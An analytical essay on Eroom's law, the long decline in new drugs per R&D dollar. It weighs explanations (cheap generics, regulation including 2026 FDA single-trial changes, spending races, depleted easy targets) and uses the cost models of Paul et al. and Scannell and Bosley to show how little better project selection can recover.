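Eroom's law no longer describes the number of new drugs per billion dollars. If that number had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen by two-thirds since 2010, and no plausible correction for delays, missing companies or inflation turns the record since then into a fall of that size. Calling the change a pause would require a reason to expect the decline to resume. The recent growth in spending is a possible reason, but a few years of falling productivity are far from a new exponential decline.

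Although the overall decline has ended, efficiency is still far below its 1950 level. Returning to that level would take an 80- to 100-fold rise, and the largest plausible gain since 2010 is about twofold. Part of that gain comes from a change in the kinds of drugs the industry makes. For drugs against common diseases, efficiency may well still be falling, only more slowly. Nobody seems to have published the data that would settle whether it is, a series from 1950 to the present that weights drugs by number of patients or by health gained.

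Time series of this kind are much better for measuring the decline than for explaining it. The sixty yearly figures lie close to one straight line, so anything that rose steadily between 1950 and 2010 will fit them. Regulation grew stricter, cheap generic drugs accumulated, budgets grew and laboratories moved from testing on animals towards testing on isolated proteins. All of these correlate with the fall, as do trends unrelated to drug research. The smoothness of the decline does help to exclude some explanations. A one-time event can't explain it, and neither can a cause that first appeared in the 1980s, since the line was already falling at about the same rate.

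Projects take about 14 years from start to launch, so if a company adopted a better method of picking early projects in 1995, it would have had little effect on approvals until about 2009, almost exactly when the line turned upward. The upturn could therefore be a delayed effect of the portfolio management methods of the 1990s, and nothing in the series rules this out. But genetics, rare diseases and a willingness to stop projects sooner could also explain it. Faster routes through the FDA could have helped as well, since 33 of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 used at least one of the agency's expedited programmes. Flat spending after 2008 would have improved the ratio even if nothing about the research had changed. The effects of these factors can't be separated, because there is only one turning point and no second drug industry that lacked one of them to serve as a comparison.

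## Explanations from history: better existing drugs, stricter regulation, larger budgets

Scannell and colleagues set two conditions for any explanation of the decline. The cause must have grown steadily, because productivity fell steadily, and it must be big enough to matter against an 80-fold fall. Many popular explanations fail one or the other. Mergers come in waves rather than growing steadily, and a tax change that adds 10% to costs would explain very little of the fall.

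Several smaller causes could together account for the whole fall, because their effects multiply. Three causes that each raised the cost of a new drug 4.3-fold over 60 years, or only 2.5% a year, would together raise it 80-fold. The causes must also have offset whatever made research cheaper. If better laboratory technology should have doubled the number of drugs per dollar, they have to account for a 160-fold fall.

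The 2012 paper proposes four causes. One is the basic research–brute force bias, the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise a drug candidate's chance of working in patients. The others are the growing stock of effective older drugs, stricter regulators, and companies' habit of throwing money at research. Many scientists prefer the simpler explanation that the easy discoveries have already been made.

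### Better than the Beatles

New drugs have to improve on older ones, which work as well after their patents expire as they did before. Scannell and colleagues compare this to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles, the Beatles' records are free and nobody gets bored with them. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes them calling this "better-than-the-Beatles problem" "progressive and intractable". Scannell puts the usual price of a generic at about 10% of the branded drug's. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%.

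The paper uses stomach ulcers as its example. Two classes of drug introduced in the 1970s and 1980s reduce stomach acid safely and effectively, and both now cost pennies a pill. Biologists know of other ways to reduce acid, and a drug that used one of them would probably have been a blockbuster in 1970, but today it has to compete with these cheap pills. One such drug, vonoprazan, is now on the market. In a trial of 1,024 patients with acid damage to the gullet, it healed 93% within eight weeks, compared with 85% for an older drug. This is a real improvement, but an insurer may reasonably decline to pay much for it.

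The old drugs therefore make research less efficient, both by driving companies out of diseases where research used to succeed and by making trials larger for the companies that stay.

### The move to harder diseases

*The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) provides the best evidence on where companies directed their research. It follows more than 28,000 compounds from 1990 onwards. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) gives these figures by disease area. The last column below multiplies the success rate by average sales to give a rough expected value for a project at its start.

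| Area | Share of projects, 1990–1999 | Share, 2000–2007 | Success rate | Average yearly sales of a branded drug | Expected yearly sales per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and immune system | 21.8% | 29.8% | 1.8% | $105m | $1.9m |
| Nervous system | 14.5% | 15.6% | 2.9% | $44m | $1.2m |
| Infections | 18.9% | 18.4% | 3.9% | $82m | $3.2m |
| Heart and circulation | 10.7% | 6.2% | 4.9% | $46m | $2.2m |
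| Urinary, genital and sex hormones | 4.0% | 2.9% | 11.8% | $21m | $2.5m |

Companies moved out of heart disease and into cancer, where approved drugs earn a lot but candidates succeed less often. They also developed more drugs for chronic diseases and for lethal diseases, which have lower success rates than drugs for acute or nonlethal ones.

The move from heart to cancer projects may well have been sensible, as the Beatles problem would lead one to expect, even though a heart project had slightly higher expected sales on these averages. Average sales describe drugs that were already on the market, many of them still under patent. The next heart drug would have to compete with cheap generic versions of those drugs, so its likely sales were much lower than the average. The success rate for cancer is probably also underestimated, because more of its projects were recent and unfinished.

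To estimate how much of the decline this move explains, Riccaboni compares the number of new drugs expected each year from projects started in 2000–2004 with the number expected from projects started in 1990–1999. The ratio is the product of three terms: the change in success rates within areas, the effect of the changing mix of areas, and the change in the number of projects. It is about 0.48, so the expected number of drugs fell by about half, which Riccaboni attributes to a dramatic change in the mix.

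The published table supports that only weakly. If each of its 11 areas keeps its own success rate and only their shares change, the average success rate falls by just 7%, from 4.5% to 4.2%. The areas are so broad that the table misses some shifts within them, and Riccaboni shows companies crowding into narrower fields such as obesity and Alzheimer's disease, where both the risk and the potential sales are high. The rest of the fall would have to come from those finer shifts or from lower success among similar projects. Some of it may not be real, because the average time from patent to launch had reached 13.9 years and a project started in 2004 was only seven years old when the paper came out.

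Drug research did shift toward harder diseases, and the Beatles problem is a good explanation of why. The evidence that this shift cut success rates by a large factor is much weaker.

### Why better old drugs mean bigger trials

A trial has to be large enough to tell a drug's effect from chance. Suppose that a company compares two equal groups of patients on some measurement such as blood pressure. The number of patients it needs in each group is about

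n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the effect size, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold, which Bishara's *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* describes as conventionally split between the two directions in which a result could differ. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

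Bishara's example is a drug that lowers average systolic blood pressure from 150 to 140. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 0.5, and each group needs about 63 patients. If an older drug already lowers the average to 145 and the company has to show that its own drug is better, the difference between the groups is 5 instead of 10, the effect size is 0.25, and each group needs about 251 patients. The new drug lowers blood pressure twice as much as the old one, but proving that it is better takes four times as many patients as proving that it works at all. If the older drug lowers the average to 142, the effect size is 0.1 and each group needs about 1,570 patients.

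Heart disease shows the same pattern. In 1994 the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study tested a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, against a placebo in 4,444 people with heart disease. Deaths fell from 12% to 8%. By 2017 nearly every such patient was taking a statin, so the makers of evolocumab had to show that it helped patients already taking one. Their trial, FOURIER, enrolled 27,564 people, about six times as many as the statin trial. The benefit was smaller, with heart attacks, strokes and related events falling from 11.3% to 9.8% and no fall in deaths.

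Diabetes trials grew too. Companies used to get a diabetes drug approved with trials of hundreds of patients each, which showed over some months that the drug lowered blood sugar. In 2013 the makers of saxagliptin reported a trial that had followed 16,492 patients, mainly to check that the drug did not cause heart attacks. Better old drugs only partly explain this growth. The FDA had asked for evidence of heart safety in 2008, after a scare over the heart risks of an earlier diabetes drug, Avandia.

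Spence (2013), in *Why I worry about large international studies*, goes further and argues that large trials are large only because the benefit is so small. This is too strong, because companies also need large trials to find rare harms, as saxagliptin shows. But small improvements in old drugs can still cause big increases in cost, because the number of patients a trial needs rises faster than the effect shrinks. This explanation has limits, since the effect must shrink about ninefold to raise the number of patients 80-fold, and large trials are only part of what a new drug costs.

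### How far the Beatles problem goes

The low price of generics can explain only the later half of the decline in research efficiency. Scannell dates health systems' growing preference for cheap generics to the 1980s, but efficiency fell about as fast before 1980 as after it. Even expensive old drugs competed with new ones, though, because doctors knew them and patients were doing well on them.

The legal requirement is also weaker than the metaphor suggests. For many diseases the FDA lets a company test its drug against a placebo, and a drug need not be better than those already on sale. Doctors and insurers do demand an improvement, but not always. Atorvastatin (Lipitor) was the fifth statin sold in the United States and became the best-selling drug in the world, although it arrived before the earlier statins had cheap generic versions.

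MM+M's *Pill plus value adds beat brand names in the age of ACOs* reports on a study by Mark Olfson and Steven Marcus of placebo-controlled trials published in four journals between 1966 and 2010. The advantage of drugs over placebo shrank markedly over that period, and larger trials did not fully explain the decline. This may be consistent with the Beatles problem, even though placebos do not improve as medicine advances, because patients in modern placebo groups often take the standard treatment as well and because companies had moved to harder diseases. But the result fits equally well with the view that the best drugs came first.

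Portfolio managers can't make old drugs worse, but they can leave crowded fields. The figures on disease areas suggest that many did, accepting lower odds of success in less crowded ones. Projects in those areas would rank higher by risk-adjusted net present value whenever the extra sales outweigh the extra failures. The method can therefore work as intended for the company while lowering the number of drugs per dollar of research spending.

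### The cautious regulator

The argument that regulation reduced productivity starts with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, around 1960. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, whereas before they had only had to show that it was safe. Scannell and colleagues describe what followed as a ratchet, in which regulators tighten the rules after each scandal and rarely loosen them. Avandia and the diabetes trials fit this pattern well. Regulation is a promising explanation for the long decline in productivity because its burden keeps growing.

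To estimate the effect of the 1962 law, the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no comparable requirement until the 1970s. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large effect for one law, but it is far smaller than the overall 80-fold decline and doesn't explain the threefold fall in Britain.

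The comparison would make the effect of the law look smaller than it was, because British companies wanted to sell in America and so had to meet American standards.

The 1992 act that let the FDA charge companies for reviews also committed the agency to deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but after a bump in the mid-1990s, research productivity kept falling as before, because companies spend most of a drug's development money before they apply for approval.

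HIV drugs are a more encouraging case for reformers. Patients were dying, activists demanded access, and the FDA moved very fast. The trial that won approval for the first drug, AZT, in 1987 had only 282 patients, and the organisers stopped it early because 19 people had died on placebo and one on AZT. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets companies rely on surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory measurement that predicts benefit, and run a confirmatory trial later (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). A series of good HIV drugs followed.

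But HIV differed in more than regulation. There was no older drug to beat, the effect on survival was enormous, and researchers could measure in a test tube whether a compound stopped the virus. A trial with 19 deaths against one would have persuaded a strict regulator too. The episode shows that a willing agency can avoid delaying a very good drug, but it is little evidence of how many mediocre candidates strict rules have stopped.

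Strict rules also keep ineffective drugs off the market, a benefit that a count of approvals records as part of the fall in research efficiency. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs that it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective. If the same share of the new drugs of the 1950s did not work, and those drugs are left out of the count, the 80-fold fall in efficiency becomes about 55-fold. This estimate is rough because many of the products reviewed were combinations or copies of other drugs.

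Stricter ethical standards may also have reduced productivity. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", and that this may have been extremely productive, though nobody proposes to return to it.

### Looser rules since 2025

The regulatory environment has relaxed a good deal since 2012, when Scannell and colleagues found it hard to see that happening to any extent. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of studies behind each approval fell steadily. From 2017 on, the most common number was one. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and benefit has become weaker, although a count of studies does not measure their size or quality.

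The FDA made this practice official in February 2026, when its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its biologics centre, announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, Congress had allowed this since 1997, so only the agency's practice changed. Draft guidance followed in June. The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026) says the draft lets a company combine either an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence or a highly persuasive trial with weaker evidence from early research.

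The earlier practice of asking for two trials protected against chance results. At the usual significance threshold, an ineffective drug has a one in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Confirmatory evidence can replace some of the protection a second trial gave, depending on its quality. In September the head of Europe's drug regulator and colleagues argued against making a single trial a rigid default.

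Makary and Prasad predicted a surge in drug development. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills points out that they cited no evidence for this, and a generous estimate suggests that the gain will be modest. Clinical trials account for $548 million of the $873 million out-of-pocket cost of a new drug. If the new default halved the cost of trials, the cost per drug would fall by 31% and the number of drugs per billion dollars would rise by 46%, which would undo about five years of Eroom's law. The default could not plausibly save that much, because it does not affect early trials and many companies already ran only one late trial.

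Other changes affect the start of development. In 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing. In September 2026 it issued a rule clarifying that companies may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models for safety tests where suitable (FDA, 2026). The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. Its effect on research efficiency will depend on whether the new tests predict harm in people better than animal tests do.

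In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA also tells companies to submit only the manufacturing data that an early trial needs, which it expects to save them 6 to 12 months before their first human trial. At a 10% cost of capital, saving a full year would cut the cost of the work done before that trial by at most 9%.

The FDA has gone further for rare diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a draft guidance from February that covers treatments made for individual patients. In October the agency announced a broader plan for more flexible reviews. An analyst quoted in Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) thought the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

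It is too early to judge the new rules by the number of approvals. This year's count is high, but the drugs approved in 2026 had spent most of their development under the old rules. If strict regulation was a main cause of the decline, efficiency should improve noticeably by the mid-2030s.

Portfolio managers can respond to strict regulation by choosing fields with lighter requirements. Cancer companies have been getting drugs approved on single trials since the 1990s. Riccaboni found that companies were starting more projects in rare diseases, with rising success rates, and credited fast-track reviews and other incentives. Choosing such a field can help one company a lot, but it raises the industry's efficiency only by changing what kind of drugs the industry makes.

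### Throwing money at it

From 1980 to 2000, large drug companies increased their research spending by nearly 11% a year but gained few additional approvals. Scannell and colleagues suspect that some of the money was wasted. They describe companies that respond to competition by adding people and resources, and managers who, in a phrase quoted by Scientific American, "equate professional success with the size of one's budget". Because profits were growing, companies were under little pressure to find out which spending worked.

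Races to be first can make such spending rational for each company but wasteful for the industry. Suppose a new target has a 10% chance of being right, developing a drug that uses it costs $60 million, and the first such drug will earn $3 billion while later ones earn nothing. A single company would expect to earn $300 million. If five equally good companies compete, each has a 2% chance of winning and correctly expects to earn $60 million, which just covers its cost. Together they spend $300 million on a project that one of them could have done for $60 million.

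Real races are less wasteful than this, because runners-up often reach the market too and count as new drugs in the series, regardless of how much they benefit patients. But when the target turns out to be wrong, every company pursuing it fails. Cancer may be the clearest example. Scannell reports around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials in 2018, chosen with laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. The potential returns are large enough that companies keep trying.

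Waste could plausibly account for a twofold or threefold fall in productivity, but it probably can't explain a large part of the decline. To explain the whole 80-fold fall, waste would have to consume almost 99% of the industry's budget. A company that avoided nine-tenths of that waste would make new drugs at about a ninth of its rivals' cost, and no large company has come close to doing so.

Rising budgets could also be a result of lower productivity. If larger trials make each drug more expensive, a company has to spend more to produce the same number of drugs, and the chart looks the same. Cockburn, writing in 2007, thought that part of the increase was a sensible response to new scientific opportunities and would bring a large return in later years. Riccaboni similarly argues that a new technology needs a long "gestation lag" before anyone learns which of its targets are worth pursuing.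 The doubling of approvals in the early 2010s gives this view some support, but approvals have hardly risen since, while large companies have increased their spending by more than a third.

Scannell and colleagues warned that companies that had spent indiscriminately might also cut indiscriminately, lowering their costs without becoming much more efficient. Industry spending was flat from 2008 to 2014, and new drugs per dollar improved. This improvement is very poor evidence that the cuts were wise, because most of the drugs approved in those years had begun development when spending was growing rapidly. A company that closed all its laboratories would still get approvals for several years, and its research would appear highly efficient until those approvals ran out. The improvement also didn't last at the largest companies, where spending per drug rose again after 2015.

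Portfolio managers can address this cause more easily than any other in the 2012 paper, since their job is to allocate money. But a manager sees only one company. In the race above, a company that drops out saves $60 million but gives up a chance at the prize worth the same amount, so it gains nothing by leaving. Independent valuations and firm budgets can restrain an empire-builder, but they have no effect on a rival making the same calculation.

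### Are the easy discoveries gone?

Many scientists would say the obvious explanation is instead that companies have already found the easy drugs, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Economists call this "fishing out", and Riccaboni puts it first among the causes of the slowdown.

The idea that the easy discoveries are gone is easily confused with the Beatles problem, because both make past success an obstacle. If the easy discoveries are gone, the next drug is harder to find, whereas under the Beatles problem it may be just as easy to find but is worth less because a good one already exists. If every generic drug vanished overnight and the Beatles problem were the main obstacle, companies could immediately make money again from new acid reducers and blood pressure pills. If the main obstacle were a lack of easy discoveries, they would struggle to find replacements that worked by new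 means.

Scannell and colleagues regard the low-hanging-fruit explanation as partly circular. People infer that the drugs of the 1950s to 1970s were easy to find because companies found them early, then use that ease to explain the early discoveries. Finding them did not feel easy at the time. James Black's team began looking for an ulcer drug in 1964, and the result, cimetidine, reached patients in 1976. Akira Endo tested about 6,000 microbes in the early 1970s to find the first statin.

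People have also announced the end of the easy discoveries before. Scannell cites speculation in a 1982 *Nature* article about "an end to the search for new drugs". The FDA approved Prozac and the first statin in 1987, and the first of the newer class of ulcer drugs in 1989. There is also no obvious shortage of things to try. By one count, drugs could plausibly act on the proteins made by about 4,500 human genes, and approved drugs act on fewer than 700 human proteins.

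The count of untouched targets is weaker evidence than it looks. A protein that a drug can reach is useful only if changing it helps a patient, and changing most of those 3,800 may well have no benefit. Companies also had a strong incentive to try the promising ones first.

Measuring difficulty by something other than the date of discovery also answers the charge of circularity. Bacteria differ from human cells in many ways, so a chemical can kill bacteria and spare human cells. A cancer cell is a slightly altered human cell, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades in an organ that is hard to sample. A biologist in 1950 could have correctly ranked bacterial infection, cancer and Alzheimer's by difficulty without knowing which would have good drugs by 2000.

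Antibiotics are a partial test of whether better existing drugs explain the decline, because resistance makes the old antibiotics less effective and creates a need for new ones. Companies have still introduced very few new classes since the 1970s, which suggests that the remaining ones are hard to find. But poor sales could also explain why there are so few. Hospitals keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent resistance, so sales are tiny, and many large companies have left the field.

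The similar declines in computer chips and other fields also support the fishing-out view. So does the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a newcomer has to learn before adding anything to a field. Riccaboni shows that the number of inventors per drug patent has risen over time, as expected if a project needs more specialists than it used to. However, other inventors cite the patents on failed drugs almost as often as those on successful ones, so part of the money spent on failures helps later projects.

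New techniques can also make hard problems easier. Nobody could have made an antibody drug in 1960, and the genetics of rare diseases was out of reach until recently. The fishing-out view therefore requires that companies have used up easy discoveries faster than new techniques added them for sixty years in a row, which is possible and consistent with the smooth decline in productivity. But portfolio managers can still do more than the gloomier versions of this view suggest, because companies can choose to move early into a newly opened field. Such fields are hard to recognise in time. Genomics looked like one in the 1990s, and companies that moved in early waited a long time for their drugs.

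## Mathematical models of choosing drug candidates

The historical explanations don't show how many more drugs a company could get for its money by choosing projects better. Two mathematical models help answer that question. Steven Paul and colleagues added up the cost of all the projects behind one approved drug, which can be used to calculate how much a company would save if it never chose a project that failed. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the choice of candidates as a statistical problem to find out what makes good ones easy or hard to recognise.

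### The most that better choices could save

The estimate of $873 million per new drug comes from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul of the drug company Eli Lilly and six colleagues. They describe a company's productivity, P, with one formula:

P ∝ (WIP × p(TS) × V) / (CT × C)

WIP ("work in process") is the number of projects under way, p(TS) is the probability of technical success, V is the value of a successful drug, CT is the time a project takes, and C is its cost. A portfolio manager can hope to raise p(TS) and V by picking better projects.

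Doubling the chance of success less than doubles productivity, despite what the formula suggests, because a project that survives one stage goes on to a more expensive one. Paul and colleagues' own cost estimate shows this by working out how many projects each stage needs for a single launch. If regulators approve 91% of applications, a company has to submit 1.1 drugs to get one approved. If 70% of drugs pass Phase III, it has to start 1.6 drugs in Phase III, and so on back to the first search for a hit, which takes 24 projects.

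| Stage | Chance of success | Cost per project | Projects per launch | Cost per launch | Same, if Phase II success doubles | Same, if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 80% | $1m | 24.3 | $24m | $12m | $1m |
| Hit to lead | 75% | $2.5m | 19.4 | $49m | $24m | $2.5m |
| Improving the lead | 85% | $10m | 14.6 | $146m | $73m | $10m |
| Animal tests | 69% | $5m | 12.4 | $62m | $31m | $5m |
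| Phase I | 54% | $15m | 8.6 | $128m | $64m | $15m |
| Phase II | 34% | $40m | 4.6 | $185m | $92m | $40m |
| Phase III | 70% | $150m | 1.6 | $235m | $235m | $150m |
| Regulatory review | 91% | $40m | 1.1 | $44m | $44m | $40m |
| Total | | | | $873m | $576m | $264m |

The stages add up to the subtotals that Schuhmacher and colleagues report for discovery, trials and submission, except in one column, which is off by a million because of rounding. The numbers of projects also look about right. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, which covers 2010 to 2019, uses different success rates and arrives at 8.5 Phase I, 5.1 Phase II and 1.8 Phase III trials per approved product.

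The last two columns are recalculated from these inputs; Paul and colleagues did not report them. Doubling the Phase II success rate from 34% to 68%, an extraordinary improvement, would halve the number of projects a company needs in Phase II and every earlier stage. The cost of a drug would fall to $576 million, a 1.5-fold gain in research efficiency. If no project ever failed, the cost would fall to $264 million. This 3.3-fold gain is the most that better selection could achieve if the cost of each stage does not change.

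That gain is small next to an 80-fold decline. At the pace of Eroom's law, it would reverse about 16 of the 60 years of decline. If $873 million is 80 times what a drug cost in 1950, a drug then cost about $11 million in the same dollars, including failures. A drug developed without any failures in 2010 would cost 24 times as much, and its Phase III trials alone would cost nearly 14 times as much. Most of the decline must therefore come from the rising cost of taking a successful drug to market, which a company can't remove by choosing better candidates.

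### How firm the limit is

The 3.3-fold limit leaves out the cost of capital. Paul and colleagues charge 11% a year on money tied up in research, which raises the cost of a drug to $1.78 billion. Without failures, the cost would be about $397 million on the same basis, so the limit rises to 4.5-fold. Including the cost of capital gives early failures more weight because the money spent on them accrues the annual charge for longer.

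It also assumes that trials cost the same however good the drug is, but a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. If better selection doubled the typical effect, and the cost of Phase III fell in proportion to the number of patients, the flawless drug would cost about $151 million before the cost of capital, a 5.8-fold gain. With both corrections, the largest possible gain is about sevenfold, less than a tenth of what would be needed to reverse an 80-fold decline.

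The success rates are uncertain as well. *Phase II failures* reports that Phase II success at 16 companies fell from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009, and puts the chance of getting from Phase III to launch at 50%. These rates would double the cost of a drug in Paul and colleagues' table to about $1.8 billion and raise the limit to 6.7-fold, because a company that is worse at choosing has more to gain from improving. Knowledge Portal describes a study with much higher success rates, in which 26% of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market. Those rates would lower the limit to 2.3-fold.

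A separate set of costs gives a similar result. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2014), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, put the out-of-pocket cost of a new drug at $1.4 billion, 30.8% of it for work before human trials. KEI, an advocacy group that works on drug prices, reproduces their average costs for the three phases, which total $339 million for a molecule that goes through all of them. KEI complains that the data on trial costs come from a confidential sample, so outsiders can't check them. On these figures, if every molecule that entered human trials succeeded, the cost of a new drug would fall 3.6-fold, to about $390 million. If the earlier work were also free, the cost would fall 4.1-fold. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes 75% of a drug's cost to failures, which also implies a limit of about fourfold.

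These calculations treat every drug as equally valuable, as Eroom's law does. A company that could identify the few most valuable drugs in advance might increase its profits, or its benefit to patients, by much more than a factor of three or four, but it would still not get many more drugs per dollar.

Drugs for rare diseases, called orphan drugs, provide a rough check from real projects. According to *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs*, 33% of orphan drugs that enter human trials succeed, compared with 10% of other drugs. Yet their clinical cost per approved drug is only 1.75 times lower, at $166 million instead of $291 million. Some of that difference comes from cheaper Phase III trials. If orphan drugs had the same trial costs as other drugs, their cost per approval would be about $224 million, 1.3 times lower than for other drugs. Tripling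 the success rate saves so little because two out of three surviving drugs would otherwise never have reached an expensive late trial.

### Failing sooner

A company that can't avoid failures can still drop weak projects early. *Torching the Haystack* (2012) presents a "Quick-Kill" model in which doing so reduces both the expected cost of research and the expected time to market.

Suppose a company had a free and perfect test, just before Phase I, for molecules that would fail in Phase II. Based on Paul and colleagues' inputs, the cost of a drug would fall by $207 million, a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency. The gain is modest because the company would already have paid to discover and develop the molecules it discarded.

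Real tests also reject good molecules. If this one caught every future failure but also rejected a quarter of the molecules that would have passed, the gain would shrink to 1.15-fold, because the company would have to make more molecules to replace them. If it rejected 42% of these good molecules, the company would save nothing. The company would not notice these mistakes, because it never gives the rejected molecules to patients.

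Scannell, in a talk also called *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, makes this objection to the probability of technical success, which companies use both to value projects and to judge managers. Suppose two companies each have 100 candidates, ten of them good, and each keeps 20. One keeps eight good candidates and the other keeps three. Both have a pass rate of 20%, so they would look equal in a portfolio review based on pass rates. Bosley added in the discussion that drug companies often promote people whose programmes have high success rates, although a low rate is usually best at an early stage.

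Models with fixed pass rates can't represent the difference between these two companies. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* (Yu, 2012) describes a detailed simulation of a research department in which each project gets a random number at each milestone and continues if the number is below a set threshold. The simulation is useful for other questions, such as why successful candidates can come in clusters with lean periods between them even when the department hasn't changed. But its projects don't differ in quality before they get their numbers, so a manager couldn't choose better ones.

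### Predictive validity

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives every drug candidate two numbers. R is its true quality, meaning how well it would do in the final test, such as the regulator's decision after full human trials. Y is its score on a decision tool, such as a laboratory test, an animal model or the opinion of an experienced chemist. The paper assumes that R and Y follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with both numbers measured in standard deviations from the average.

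The correlation between Y and R, written ρ, is the tool's predictive validity. At 1 the tool ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 its ranking is no better than chance. Scannell and Bosley distinguish predictive validity from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Using more mice makes a result more reliable, but it does not make mice a better model of people.

A company pursues the candidates with scores at or above a decision threshold, yₜ. A candidate is truly good if its quality is at or above a reference threshold, rₜ. The positive predictive value is the share of the pursued candidates that are good:

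PPV = P(Y ≥ yₜ and R ≥ rₜ) / P(Y ≥ yₜ)

Raising the decision threshold usually raises this share, but the company then has to test more candidates to find one that passes. A threshold of 2.32 standard deviations lets through one candidate in 100, and 3.09 lets through one in 1,000. In this model, therefore, testing more candidates per pass is equivalent to setting a stricter threshold. A higher reference threshold makes good candidates rarer and lowers the positive predictive value even if the tool is no worse, as one would expect in a disease that already has good drugs.

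Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 often increases the positive predictive value more than testing ten times as many candidates does. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues gave an example in a 2022 follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a company tests 10,000 and pursues the one that scores best. With a correlation of 0.4, that candidate has a 5% chance of being good. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 10%. To reach 10% with a correlation of 0.4, the company would have to test about 400,000 candidates, 40 times as many.

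Conversely, a company that made its screening 40 times faster but let the correlation fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would be no better off. Few would notice the fall. Scannell recalls that as a working biologist he would have seen no real difference between a chart with a correlation of 0.6 and one with 0.7.

### Adding more tests

Most companies put candidates through several tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley also modelled this, assuming that one candidate in ten is good and that each test passes the top tenth of the starting candidates. All the tests were equally correlated with one another and with true quality.

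| Correlation | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |

The single good test misses fewer good candidates, and a larger share of the candidates it passes are good. With four tests at a correlation of 0.3, a company would screen about 739 candidates for each good one it found, and more than half of those it pursued would still be bad.

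An extra test can make the choice worse. Suppose that a first test has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The candidates in its top tenth are on average 0.88 standard deviations better than the average candidate. If a company adds a second test that has no correlation with quality but a correlation of 0.8 with the first test, and keeps only candidates in the top tenth on both, that advantage falls to about 0.52 standard deviations. Candidates that do well on both tests tend to have whatever both tests measure, which in this example is unrelated to helping patients. The company could easily mistake the agreement between the tests for confirmation that the candidates are good.

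Combining two tests can be more useful when their results disagree. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with quality and none with each other, the best weighted average of their scores has a correlation of 0.57 with quality. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average reaches only 0.42. Scannell and colleagues apply this to a dispute about whether different collections of cancer cell lines give consistent results. If the results are inconsistent, which critics consider a flaw, pooling them would help more than if they were consistent.

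### Picking the best of a few projects

A portfolio committee does not screen 10,000 compounds. It may have ten or thirty projects, and for that a simpler version of the same mathematics is enough. In the bivariate normal model, a project's expected quality is its score multiplied by the correlation, because the rest of its quality is unrelated to the score and averages out to zero. So if a committee picks the top-scoring project out of *n*, then

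expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among *n* projects

The highest of ten scores from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.51 and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Multiplying by the correlation gives:

| Correlation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
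| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |

A committee with ten projects and a correlation of 0.5 does slightly better than one with 100 projects and a correlation of 0.3. Collecting ten times as many ideas is expensive, and the additional ones are likely to be worse.

The table also shows why forecasts of the gain from portfolio management are so high. At a correlation of 0.3, the best-scoring of ten projects looks 1.54 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.46 better. The remaining 70% of its apparent advantage is luck in the scoring. A company that took its scores at face value would overestimate the benefit of choosing by a factor of more than three. SmithKline Beecham's projected gain of $2.6 billion came from valuations of this kind. Nobody knows how well those valuations correlated with what the projects turned out to be worth, so the right discount could be larger or smaller than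 70%.

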